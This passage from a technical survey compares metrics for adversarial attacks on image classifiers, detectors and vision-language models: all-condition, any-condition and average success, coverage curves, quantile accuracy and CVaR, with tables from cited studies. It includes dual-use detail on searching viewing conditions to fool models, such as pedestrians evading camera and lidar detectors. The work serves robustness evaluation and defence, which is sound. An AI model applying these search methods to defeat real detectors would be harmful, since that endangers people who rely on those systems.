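Readers usually cannot work out all-condition success from published averages because the limits are so wide. Several recent papers pursue something like all-condition success but still publish averages. Lou and colleagues state the min-max goal, then replace it with a method that needs less computation and samples hard conditions more often. With their settings, raising a condition's difficulty score by 1 makes it 2.7 times as likely to be sampled. They prove that this amounts to minimising a smooth upper bound on the worst loss, although the bound can fall substantially without the attack succeeding in every condition. Their simulated test set has 4,320 images, covering six kinds of weather, four distances and 180 camera directions. They report average precision over the whole set and over subsets of it, but not whether any camouflage worked in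 every condition.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, generated simulated pedestrians meant to escape both a camera-based detector and one that combines a camera with lidar, which measures distance by laser. They say they want the detectors to fail across viewpoints rather than in a single "lucky" pose. Their joint success rate of 64.0% is the rate at which both detectors missed the pedestrian, averaged over four viewpoints. It does not measure success in every condition, because the share of pedestrians that both detectors missed from all four viewpoints could be anything from zero to 64%.

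Li and colleagues also cite a standard deviation of 5.3 points across viewpoints as a sign of stability. A low spread means that the attack succeeds about equally often from each viewpoint, which could happen even if a different quarter of the pedestrians failed from each side. The spread can also be low because an attack is ineffective from every viewpoint. The ordinary simulated pedestrians had a spread of only 2.7 points.

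*AngleRoCL* (2025) proposes an "angle-aware" success rate for patches, which integrates the success rate over viewing angles with a weight for each angle. This is average success, with the weights as the transformation distribution. With equal weights, a patch that always worked in nine-tenths of the angle range and never in the rest would score 90%.

### Which conditions are on the list

All-condition success is arguably arbitrary, since adding conditions can lower it but never raise it. When Wang and colleagues added a seventh version, rotated by 30 degrees, in their earlier paper, all-condition success under EOT fell by 6.6 to 7.6 points across the four models, while average success fell by about half a point. Rotation wasn't the hardest version for any of the models. The seven-version test used new altered images, so the objects aren't identical, but the pattern is consistent. For every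 model, min-max with seven versions scored lower than EOT with six, so the extra condition made more difference than the choice of attack.

An all-condition success figure is interpretable only with the list of conditions tested. Average success similarly depends on the weights, and the remedy is similar. Testers can agree on a list, publish it, and compare only attacks tried in every condition on it. They need to fix the list before testing, or they could drop the one condition in which their objects fail. If they also publish the full success table, readers can remove the conditions that don't apply to them and recount. Near-duplicate conditions distort all-condition success less than average success. The three similar-looking versions make up half of model A's average success but probably lower its all-condition success only slightly more than one of them would.

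Angle and distance probably deserve the most detail in a list of viewing conditions. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, found that success fell as the range of viewing angles and camera distances widened. The target object and the viewpoint mattered more than the weather, although the experiments did not isolate the weather's effect.

Even a long list of test conditions only samples a continuous range. Two of Eykholt and colleagues' stop signs worked in all fifteen combinations of distance and angle. If those combinations had been drawn at random, a perfect score would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 18% of conditions. Chance can also make an object look worse than it is. With one photograph per condition, an object that works 98% of the time in each of fifteen conditions has only a 74% chance of succeeding in all of them. Taking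 several photographs per condition helps, if the tester decides beforehand how many must succeed.

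## Success in at least one condition

Any-condition success counts every object that fools the model at least once. In the notation used for all-condition success,

$$\text{any-condition success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{c \in C}\, s_{jc}$$

Defenders face this worst case when an attacker needs only one success per object and can choose the condition for each object separately. For example, someone trying to get pictures past an upload filter can rotate each one by a different angle.

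Someone who hangs four signs under one lamp has less choice, because all four get the same light. The best that this attacker can do is

$$\max_{c \in C}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{jc}$$

which is the fullest column of the success table. In the invented table of four objects, that was 75%, against an any-condition success of 100%.

A paper that reports the success rate for each condition shows the highest of those rates, but the rates can be consistent with a wide range of values for any-condition success. When an attack works on 20% of objects in each of five conditions, any-condition success is 20% if the same objects succeed every time and 100% if each object succeeds in exactly one condition.

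### Three ways to search

When angle and position can take any value within a range, a tester has to search for a combination that fools the classifier. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared three search methods on otherwise unaltered images, so the rotation and shift alone are the attack. Each row of the success table is one image, and a mark means that the classifier misread it after it was rotated and shifted. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet.

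*Grid search* tries every combination on a fixed list. The paper's list had 775, from 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts. *Worst-of-k* draws $k$ transformations at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With $k=1$ it measures the average, and as $k$ grows it approaches an exhaustive search. Both methods need only the model's outputs. *Gradient search* also needs access to the model's internals. It starts from a random transformation and takes 200 steps. At each step, it calculates how a slight change in angle or shift would affect the model's loss and moves in the direction that raises it.

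The table shows the accuracy of classifiers with standard training:

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Found by gradient search | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Any-condition success over the grid is 100% minus the last row, or 97.2% for CIFAR-10 and 68.6% for ImageNet. These figures include ordinary classification errors, because the grid includes the untouched image. Of the images that the classifier labeled correctly when they were untouched, 97.0% for CIFAR-10 and 58.6% for ImageNet were misclassified at one or more points on the grid.

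Rotating an image can push its corners out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border around each image to prevent cropping, using classifiers trained on bordered images. Grid accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so cropping can't be the main cause.

These networks are long out of date, but the difference between the rows still matters when choosing a metric. The CIFAR-10 attack worked 39% of the time on average, but an attacker who could choose the angle and shift for each picture would almost always succeed.

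### Why gradient search does badly

On both datasets, 200 gradient steps did about as well as one random transformation. This is surprising, because gradients work very well for attacks that change individual pixels. Earlier work on those attacks found that different local maxima of the loss tend to be about equally high, so it matters little which one the search reaches. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many local maxima, often low ones. Following the gradient leads to a nearby maximum, even if there is a higher one ten degrees away. The angles that fool a classifier also don't form one continuous range. For example, it may misclassify a picture at 10 degrees, classify it correctly at 14 and misclassify it again at 20.

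Testing a model only with gradient search can make it look much safer than it is. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to resist rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was 91.8% on unmodified images, 89.9% on rotations and shifts found by gradient search, and 69.7% on those found by grid search. Gradient search alone would have put the drop in accuracy at 2 points instead of 22. Even so, gradient search worked well for finding training examples, and some of their most robust networks were trained with it.

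Other adaptive searches can also perform poorly. In *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, Barbany Mayor (2020) tested a simple evolutionary search on classifiers of handwritten digits. The search randomly varies the best transformation found so far and keeps any improvement. It reduced accuracy to 37.6% with 10 tries and did no better with 100. Ten independent random draws reduced accuracy to 27.2%, and the 775-point grid reduced it to zero. Barbany Mayor suspects that the evolutionary search samples too little near the limits of the allowed range, where most of the damaging transformations lie.

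Grid search is reliable but takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. Adding a shear and separate horizontal and vertical scaling, with only five values each, would turn 775 combinations into 96,875. Random sampling keeps the computation manageable, but its result depends on the number of draws. With these three parameters added, one of Barbany Mayor's classifiers, trained to resist such changes, had an accuracy of 75.9% against the worst of 10 draws and 39.6% against the worst of 100. A worst-of-$k$ figure is hard to interpret without the value of $k$, and it is weak evidence of how the classifier would do against an attacker who gets many more tries.

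### What the average leaves open

If a random transformation had the same 60.9% chance of leaving any CIFAR-10 image correctly classified, the chance that an image would be classified correctly under all ten independent draws would be $0.609^{10}$, or 0.7%. The actual accuracy under worst-of-10 was 20.1%, because transformations cause errors on some images much less often than on others.

Let $p_j$ be the share of transformations under which the classifier reads image $j$ correctly. The image survives $k$ independent draws with probability $p_j^k$, so

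$$\text{expected worst-of-}k\text{ accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j^{\,k}$$

The average accuracy determines this sum only for $k=1$. With an average of 60.9%, worst-of-10 accuracy could be as low as 0.7%, if every image were equally likely to be classified correctly, or as high as 60.9%, if each image were classified correctly either always or never.

An invented example comes close to the published figures. Suppose a classifier labels 22% of images correctly under 99% of transformations, and the rest correctly under 50%. Its average accuracy is then 61%, and its accuracy under the worst of 10 random transformations is 20%. With 775 random transformations, worst-case accuracy would be almost zero, because even the more robust images fail under 1% of transformations and that many draws will almost certainly include a failure. Ten draws are enough to find a failure for nearly all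 the less robust images, but it takes many more to distinguish an image that is nearly always classified correctly from one that always is.

The real results also show that classifiers with similar average accuracy can have very different grid accuracy. The ImageNet classifier was only 2.5 points more accurate than the CIFAR-10 one under a random transformation, but its grid accuracy was eleven times as high. The two measures can even rank models differently. Engstrom and colleagues tested a second CIFAR-10 classifier, trained to resist small pixel changes. It was less accurate than the standard one under random transformations (58.3% against 60.9%) but more accurate on the grid (6.0% against 2.8%).

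Accuracy on untouched images is also a poor guide to any-condition success. Engstrom and colleagues' standard network and Barbany Mayor's both classified about 99% of untouched handwritten digits correctly, within 0.3 percentage points of each other. Over the same ranges of rotation and shift, and with grids of the same size, accuracy fell to 26.0% for Engstrom and colleagues' network and to zero for Barbany Mayor's. Any-condition success therefore has to be measured on the model the defender will use.

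### Training on random or on bad conditions

Engstrom and colleagues also asked whether training could close the gap. One method, random augmentation, turns and shifts each training image at random within the ranges that the attacker may use. The other, worst-of-10 training, tries ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, which takes about six times as long. On ImageNet the results were:

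| Training | Untouched | One random transformation | Grid | Fooled on the grid, among images read correctly untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 58.6% |
| Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% | 50.1% |
| Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 30.7% |

Augmentation raised average accuracy by 5 points, compared with 10 for worst-of-10 training. On the grid, it gained 1.5 points, compared with 21. A defender comparing average accuracy might reasonably have chosen augmentation because it takes less computation, and got almost no protection from an attacker who picks the angle.

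Augmentation looks slightly better in the last column. The augmented classifier was 10 percentage points less accurate on untouched images, so more of its grid failures were errors it would have made anyway. But with shifts and no rotation, its grid accuracy was only 45.7%, compared with 60.4% for the standard classifier.

Augmentation can work better than this. On CIFAR-10 it raised grid accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%, and worst-of-10 training reached 69.2%. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the network's outputs for the original and transformed images, which raised grid accuracy on the same dataset from 71.2% to 77.5% in their tests. Drawing 20 transformations instead of 10 during training added less than a percentage point and took about three times as long.

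A defender can also reduce what an attacker gains by choosing the viewing condition, even after training is finished. Engstrom and colleagues had the classifier label several slightly turned and shifted copies of each incoming picture and output the most common label. Combined with worst-of-10 training, this raised grid accuracy on ImageNet to 56.5%, still well below the 74.9% that the same classifier with voting reached on untouched images.

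### Is the grid fine enough?

A grid misses any failure between two of its points, so it can only understate any-condition success over the full range. Yang and colleagues checked how much this matters by replacing the 775 combinations with 7,500, using 10 shifts in each direction and 75 angles. Accuracy fell by a further 0.4 to 2.5 points across three datasets and three training methods.

That is reassuring for the networks they tested, but all of them had been trained for robustness. A standard CIFAR-10 network has little accuracy left to lose on a finer grid. It is unclear how much a finer grid would reduce the accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' standard ImageNet classifier, which was still 31% on a grid that moved the picture 12 pixels at a time.

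A grid can also happen to match a model's design. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested image classifiers on shifts in which content that leaves one edge of the picture re-enters at the opposite edge. They used two grids of 169 shifts each, one in whole-pixel steps up to 6 pixels and the other in half-pixel steps up to 3 pixels.

| Classifier | Untouched | Whole-pixel grid | Half-pixel grid |
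|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| Built to ignore whole-pixel shifts | 81.3% | 81.3% | 78.2% |
| Built to tolerate fractional shifts too | 81.8% | 81.3% | 81.1% |

The second classifier's design guarantees the same answer after any whole-pixel shift of this kind, so the first grid could not have revealed a failure, however many points it had. The half-pixel grid revealed failures within half the range. Real camera movements aren't limited to whole-pixel shifts, so the half-pixel grid is more informative here. Adding some random off-grid transformations to any grid would take little extra work and could catch failures that the grid misses.

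### Worst poses on newer models

More recent work searches over an object's pose in three dimensions. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a single photograph. The software cuts out the main object and reconstructs it in 3D, then turns, moves or resizes it and blends it back into the scene. An evolutionary search looks for poses that cause a model to make errors. A second model scores how natural the pictures look, so that the search doesn't just produce broken images.

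The accuracy of one version of OpenCLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with text, was 98.0% on the original photographs, 62.6% on average in random poses and 18.0% in the worst pose found. The search produces a distribution of bad poses, and the 18.0% is the accuracy at its centre. Accuracy on random draws from the same distribution was 54.0%, not much worse than in completely random poses. This suggests that the worst poses occupy small regions, and that an attacker who can't position an object precisely would gain much less.

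The loss of accuracy was also smaller with real objects. Ruan and colleagues took twelve everyday items, searched for bad poses digitally and then reproduced those poses on video. OpenCLIP correctly classified every ordinary photograph, none of the generated pictures and 51.3% of the video frames. The researchers attribute the higher accuracy on video to the camera and to differences between generated and real images. A search for the worst picture will also pick up flaws in the simulation, so these flaws probably affect any-condition success more than they affect average success.

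For GPT-4o, a commercial model since superseded, accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 75.4% to 56.3% in random poses and 50.3% in the worst poses found. Ruan and colleagues searched for the worst poses using a different model's image encoder, then showed the resulting pictures to GPT-4o. A search that could query GPT-4o directly might well have found worse poses and widened the six-point gap between random and worst.

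*Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar search to models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks under normal conditions, 56% with objects turned at random and 83% with objects in the worst orientation found. On the set of long tasks, its failure rate rose from 46.3% under normal conditions to 60% with random lighting changes and 89% with the worst lighting found. The rotation figures need some caution because the search could place objects in any orientation, including on their side, and a cup lying down may be harder to pick up even for a robot that sees it perfectly.

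Small changes to flat images still affect current vision-language models, though much less than they affected the old classifiers. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-2B on multiple-choice questions about pictures. For 16 to 17% of images, at least one small shift, or one small crop or added border, changed the answer. Text written over the picture changed 19.2% of individual answers, and changed the answer at least once for 23.9% of images. For those images, the answer therefore changed under about 80% of the overlays on average. The average is close to the any-condition figure here because the same images fail repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, the average was 39% and the any-condition figure was 97%.

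A changed answer isn't always wrong. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) points out that rotating a picture could affect the correct answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" Only two of the 27 changes its test applies to each image are rotations, by 30 degrees in either direction. Since the angles that fooled Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers were scattered across the range, a test at two angles could miss many failures between them.

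### Altered objects need the same search as plain ones

An attacker can both alter an object's appearance and choose the viewing condition. When Engstrom and colleagues combined small pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. Any-condition success for an altered object therefore mixes the effect of the alteration with the effect of searching for a bad view, and the effect of the search can be large. A fair control is to run the same search on the unaltered object. If the search finds a failing view for 59% of plain signs and 70% of altered ones, an attacker could have achieved most of the 70% without any pattern.

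The problem is much smaller for attacks that need a particular wrong label. In Athalye and colleagues' tests of flat images, plain pictures got the target label 0.01% of the time. That is an average of 0.1 hits per picture over 1,000 transformations, so at most about 10% of the pictures can have produced that label even once. But the average error rate was 30%, so if any wrong label counts, the classifier could have misclassified every plain picture at least once.

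## Success in most conditions: quantiles and coverage curves

All-condition success counts an object that fails in one condition out of a hundred the same as one that never works, and any-condition success counts an object that works in only one of the hundred the same as one that always works. To distinguish these cases, a tester can count the objects that work in at least a given fraction of conditions, such as half or 80%. A coverage curve shows this count for every such fraction.

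### The coverage curve

Let $s_j$ be the share of conditions in which object $j$ works, weighting each condition by its probability. For $N$ objects, the height of the curve at level $q$ is

$$G(q) = \frac{\text{number of objects with } s_j \ge q}{N}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1$$

In the invented table of four objects, with all conditions equally likely, A works in 100% of conditions, B in 80%, C in 40% and D in 20%. With $q$ on the horizontal axis, the curve starts at 100%, because every object works in some conditions. It stays there up to $q = 20\%$, then drops to 75% because D no longer counts. It drops to 50% after $q = 40\%$, when C no longer counts, and to 25% after $q = 80\%$, when B no longer counts. It stays at 25% up to $q = 100\%$, because A works in every condition.

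The height just to the right of zero is any-condition success, here 100%. The height at $q = 1$ is all-condition success, 25%. The area under the curve is average success:

$$\int_0^1 G(q)\,dq \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

This holds because each object adds a strip of height $1/N$ and length $s_j$. In the example, the area is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.6, which matches the 60% from counting marks. The two end points match exactly only if every condition has nonzero probability. When the angle varies continuously, any single angle has probability zero, so an object that fails at only one angle still has $s_j = 1$.

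Changing the weights moves the middle of the curve but not its ends. If 60% of the camera's views are head-on and the other four conditions make up 10% each, C works in 70% of conditions instead of 40%, which raises the share of objects that work in at least 60% of conditions from 50% to 75%.

The middle of the curve is also less sensitive to a rare extra condition. Adding fog, in which no object works, with a probability of 2% would reduce all-condition success to zero but leave the share of objects that work in at least 75% of conditions at 50%. The share that work in at least 80% of conditions, however, would fall from 50% to 25%, because B would now work in only 78.4%. A single point on the curve can be misleading when it lies next to a step, which is a good reason to publish the whole curve.

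Average success only loosely constrains the coverage curve. If the average is $a$, the share of objects that reach success level $q$ is at least $(a-q)/(1-q)$ and at most $a/q$, with both bounds limited to the range 0 to 1. Athalye and colleagues' rendered objects averaged 83.4% success. Given only that average, the share that worked in at least 80% of poses could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

Engstrom and colleagues published curves of this kind for their rotated and shifted images. Of the images the classifier got right when unaltered, they plotted the share it got wrong at or above each fraction of the grid points. The standard network misclassified 74% of the handwritten digits at one or more grid points, but only about 10% at a fifth or more of them. Most of the vulnerable digits therefore failed on less than a fifth of the grid. An attacker would have to search for those failures,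 whereas a random rotation and shift would often make the network misclassify the 10%.

### The median object and the median condition

A quantile is the value that a chosen share of cases fall at or below. The median, for example, is the 50% quantile. In a success table, quantiles can be taken over objects or over conditions, and the two can rank attacks differently.

Suppose attacks X and Y each produce five objects, and a tester tries every object in five equally likely conditions, one of which is glare. Three of the objects from X work in all five conditions, and the other two always fail. All of the objects from Y fail in glare, but in each of the other four conditions only one fails, a different one each time.

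| Attack | Median object works in | Success rate in the median condition | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% of conditions | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 60% of conditions | 80% | 64% |

X is better for an attacker who can test the objects beforehand and keep one that works, while Y is better for one who has to put up all five at once and hope for no glare. The coverage curve gives the median object's success rate, which is the level at which the curve falls through 50%. It doesn't give the success rate in the median condition, because it doesn't record which conditions each object failed in.

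Published work uses both orders of calculation. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, average over pictures first and then take a quantile over conditions. One of their datasets contains wildlife photographs from many automatic cameras, and each camera is a condition. They compute a model's average loss for each camera and find the $\alpha$-quantile, the value that a share $\alpha$ of cameras stay below. They then look for the model with the lowest $\alpha$-quantile. Since a new camera could produce a higher loss than any seen so far, they smooth the distribution of losses so that it extends past the largest observed loss.

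In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) reverse the order, taking a quantile over conditions for each picture and then averaging over pictures.

### Robust to most perturbations

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, a guide to the field, defines *probabilistic robustness* as the probability that a model's answer stays the same when its input is randomly perturbed. This is the usual definition, and it is the defender's counterpart of average success. Robey and colleagues instead allow the model a fixed share of errors on each input. They draw perturbations $\delta$ of an input $x$ from a fixed distribution and choose a tolerance $\rho$. A model $h$ is robust on $x$, whose correct label is $y$, if

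$$P_{\delta}\big[h(x+\delta) \ne y\big] \;\le\; \rho$$

The model's *quantile accuracy* is the share of test inputs that meet this standard. It equals 100% minus the height of the coverage curve just to the right of $q = \rho$. At a tolerance of 20%, the model in the invented table is robust only to D, so its quantile accuracy is 25%.

In the group's experiments, the perturbations were small random changes to pixels rather than changes of view. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

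| Training | Unaltered | Random perturbations, average | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 10% | Quantile accuracy, ρ = 1% | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Adversarial training trains a model on the most damaging perturbation that a gradient search can find for each picture. It scores worse than standard training at a tolerance $\rho$ of 10% and better at 1%, so the ranking of those two models depends on the choice of $\rho$. The group's own method does best of the three at both tolerances but worst against an optimised attack.

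Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found that under Robey and colleagues' definition, a model can misclassify the original picture and still count as robust on it if it classifies most of the perturbed versions correctly. They fix this by counting the picture as a failure if the model misclassifies either the original or more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbed versions. A road sign has no equivalent of the original picture, but a defender could adapt the fix by naming conditions, such as head-on in daylight, in which the model must always be right, and applying the tolerance $\rho$ to the rest.

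### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Counting errors ignores how wrong the model is each time. To take this into account, Robey and colleagues replace errors with losses. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. Suppose that for one sign, in ten equally likely conditions, the losses are

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 2.0 and 6.0.

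If the model chooses between two labels, it misreads the sign whenever the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens here in three conditions. The average loss is 1.07. The worst-case measure is the *supremum*, the smallest number that no loss exceeds, and here it is 6.0.

The **ρ-essential supremum** relaxes this by allowing some exceptions. It is the smallest number $u$ for which losses above $u$ have a total probability of at most $\rho$:

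$$\rho\text{-}\mathrm{ess\,sup}\;\ell \;=\; \inf\{\,u : P(\ell > u) \le \rho\,\}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, at most two of the ten losses may exceed $u$. Three losses exceed 0.5, but only two (2.0 and 6.0) exceed 0.9, so the smallest allowed $u$ is 0.9. It rises to 2.0 with $\rho = 0.1$ and to 6.0 with $\rho = 0$.

In finance this quantity is called the **value at risk**, the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. It is the $1-\rho$ quantile of the losses, although one formula in Robey and colleagues' paper gives the $\rho$ quantile. Bungert and colleagues label the value at risk by the probability that the loss exceeds it, while Eastwood and colleagues use the probability that the loss stays within it, so value at risk "at level 0.05" in one paper can be the same number as "at level 0.95" in another.

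Value at risk ignores the size of the losses beyond it. If the largest loss in the example were 60 instead of 6, it would still be 0.9 at $\rho = 0.2$. **Conditional value at risk** is the average of the worst share $\rho$ of losses, so it would rise from (2.0 + 6.0)/2 = 4.0 to 31. An equivalent formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR} \;=\; \min_{\alpha}\;\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

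For the original ten losses, $\alpha = 0.9$ gives 0.9 + 0.62/0.2 = 4.0. This quantity is never below the value at risk. Robey and colleagues train their models to lower it, rather than the value at risk itself, because gradient methods handle it much more easily.

Both measures can also be computed from a success table, with the model's loss taken as 1 where the attack works and 0 elsewhere. The value at risk for object $j$ is then 1 if $s_j$ exceeds $\rho$ and 0 otherwise, which is equivalent to Robey and colleagues' pass-or-fail test. The conditional value at risk is $s_j/\rho$, capped at 1. Its mean over all objects equals the average height of the coverage curve between 0 and $\rho$.

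In the invented table with $\rho = 0.4$, A, B and C each score 1 and D scores 0.5, so the mean is 87.5%. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the mean approaches any-condition success, and at $\rho = 1$ it equals average success. Conditional value at risk therefore gives a defender a continuous scale between those two measures, without the jumps of a pass-or-fail threshold.

### How many photographs a small tolerance needs

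Suppose a tester photographs an object $n$ times in independently drawn conditions, and the model reads it correctly every time. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Showing that the model fails in no more than 1% of conditions takes about 300 photographs with no errors, and showing 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the model makes one error, the 1% limit requires about 470 photographs. These numbers are for one object, so testing 50 objects at 1% would take at least 15,000 photographs.

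Weak inputs can pass a test that uses too few random perturbations. Robey and colleagues used 100 per picture to measure average accuracy. In a test of that size, a picture that the model misclassifies under 3% of perturbations would have about a 20% chance of producing at most one error, and so appearing to meet a 1% tolerance.

Small samples also distort the shape of the coverage curve. Suppose every object in a set works in exactly half of conditions, and the tester photographs each one in five random conditions. About 19% of the objects will work in four or five of the photographs, and so seem to work in at least 80% of conditions. The area under the curve is still right on average, but the curve makes the objects look more different than they are.

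In a simulation, drawing conditions costs little, but plain sampling can still miss very rare errors. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate their probability with *multi-level splitting*. The method needs a score for how close each input comes to causing an error, with zero or more meaning an error. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one. The procedure runs as follows:

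1. Draw 10,000 inputs at random and find the threshold that the top tenth of scores reach.
2. Copy those top inputs until there are 10,000 again, then move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the threshold.
3. Find the threshold for the top tenth of the new set, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

Each round lowers the estimated probability by a factor of ten. If six rounds pass before the threshold reaches zero, and 40% of the inputs then cause errors, the estimate is 0.4 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would find such an error once in 2.5 million draws on average, whereas this procedure estimates its probability through a series of more common events. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the procedure stops and returns zero.

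Webb and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had shown that 172 of the 500 properties the network should satisfy fail for at least one input. Ten billion plain draws per property found no violations of the eight properties with the rarest violations, but splitting found violations of all 172. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting, compared with 3 minutes with plain draws.

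Splitting is not useful with a camera, because each round involved up to ten million evaluations at inputs the algorithm chose. A tester could use it to search a simulation for rare bad views, then set up and photograph those views. According to Zhao, the existing estimators for changes such as rotation and translation rely on plain sampling.

### Is the worst case too conservative?

Robey and colleagues justify ignoring a small share of perturbations by arguing that a few rare events cause most of the difficulty of worst-case robustness. They argue that a model trained against the worst case overcompensates for these events and loses ordinary accuracy. Eastwood and colleagues similarly call worst-case solutions too conservative, because the worst conditions are unlikely to occur. The argument is fairly strong for random pixel noise, but much of it doesn't apply to viewing conditions.

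With pixel noise, the standard CIFAR-10 model met the 1% tolerance on 79% of pictures, yet an optimised attack fooled it on nearly all of them. So for most pictures, damaging perturbations exist but are rare, making up less than 1% of the total.

For rotations and shifts, by contrast, Engstrom and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 classifier got only 20.1% of pictures right under all of ten random transformations. A picture that meets the 1% tolerance would be classified correctly in all ten draws at least 90% of the time, so at most about 22% of pictures can have met it. The other 78% or more were misclassified in more than 1% of views.

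The effect of worst-case training on ordinary accuracy also varies. Adversarial training on pixel changes lowered ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 points, but training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts did not lower it on ImageNet. Worst-case training may be the better choice even for random pixel noise, because *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that it usually improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose.

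There is also a mathematical argument that a small tolerance removes most of the extra error that comes with robustness. Robey and colleagues analyse an idealised task with two bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions and random shifts drawn uniformly from a ball. For any tolerance $\rho$ above zero, the extra error shrinks towards zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{d}$ as $d$ grows, but at $\rho = 0$ it doesn't shrink. The error shrinks when $\rho$ is above zero because, in many dimensions, almost every random shift is nearly perpendicular to the one direction that would carry a point across the class boundary.

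A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, and only 1% of random shifts move a point more than about 4% of the ball's radius in the harmful direction. Viewing conditions have far fewer dimensions. With three, which could stand for angle, distance and camera height, 1% of shifts move the point more than 88% of the radius, so ignoring the worst 1% would barely make the defender's task easier. Real images respond to angle in a more complicated way than this model assumes, but the mathematics gives little reason to expect the same benefit for viewing conditions.

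A tolerance doesn't always make learning easier, either. Robey and colleagues prove that for some sets of classifiers, learning to be robust with a tolerance takes no more training examples than learning to be accurate in the ordinary sense. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) constructs another set that contains a perfect classifier, but even with a tolerance, no method that must choose from the set can reliably find a good one, however many examples it gets.

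The main objection to quantiles is that a rare condition's probability is irrelevant if an attacker can select that condition. For example, the probabilistically robust model has an accuracy of 88.55% at a 1% tolerance but only 0.71% against an attack. Webb and colleagues concede that their measure may not suit cases with "an explicit and effective adversary", and Zhao assigns worst-case measures to security and probabilistic ones to reliability. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) goes further in the probabilistic direction by deliberately giving less weight to the most damaging examples. That makes sense for random noise, but an attacker would look for those examples.

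One reply is that physical attackers can't control viewing conditions as precisely as they can control the pixels of a digital file. For example, they can't place a sign at an exact angle to a moving camera. The worst poses that Ruan and colleagues found for OpenCLIP also lost much of their effect when the pose varied around them. A rare failure may therefore be hard to exploit, depending on how $\rho$ compares with the attacker's precision.

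Suppose angle, distance and height are uniformly distributed, and the attacker can hold each within a tenth of its range. The attacker can then confine the view to 0.1% of all conditions. A model that fails only in that region would easily meet a tolerance of 1%, but would fail every time against this attacker. To be sure that the model works in at least half of any region that small, the defender would need a tolerance of 0.05%, which requires about 6,000 photographs per object without an error. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the failures form one block, but the angles that fooled Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers were scattered.

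Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose a more general approach for when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. They define a set of possible distributions and report the model's accuracy under the worst one. The result is ordinary worst-case accuracy if the set includes distributions that put all their probability on a single perturbation, and average accuracy if the set contains only one distribution. For viewing conditions, the set could represent how precisely an attacker can control the view.

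One CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the pictures it classified correctly when unaltered was 97.2% under uniform pixel noise, 76.3% under the worst distribution that the group's search found, and zero against a strong attack. The 76.3% may be too high, because the search can miss worse distributions. The group proves that letting the distribution depend on the picture can only lower the minimum, yet in one comparison their search found a minimum of 84.2% when the distribution could depend on the picture and 73.3% when it couldn't. The first search must have missed distributions that reduce accuracy by at least another 10.9 points, so a defender can't rely on the search's result as a guaranteed minimum.

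## How well simulated success predicts printed objects

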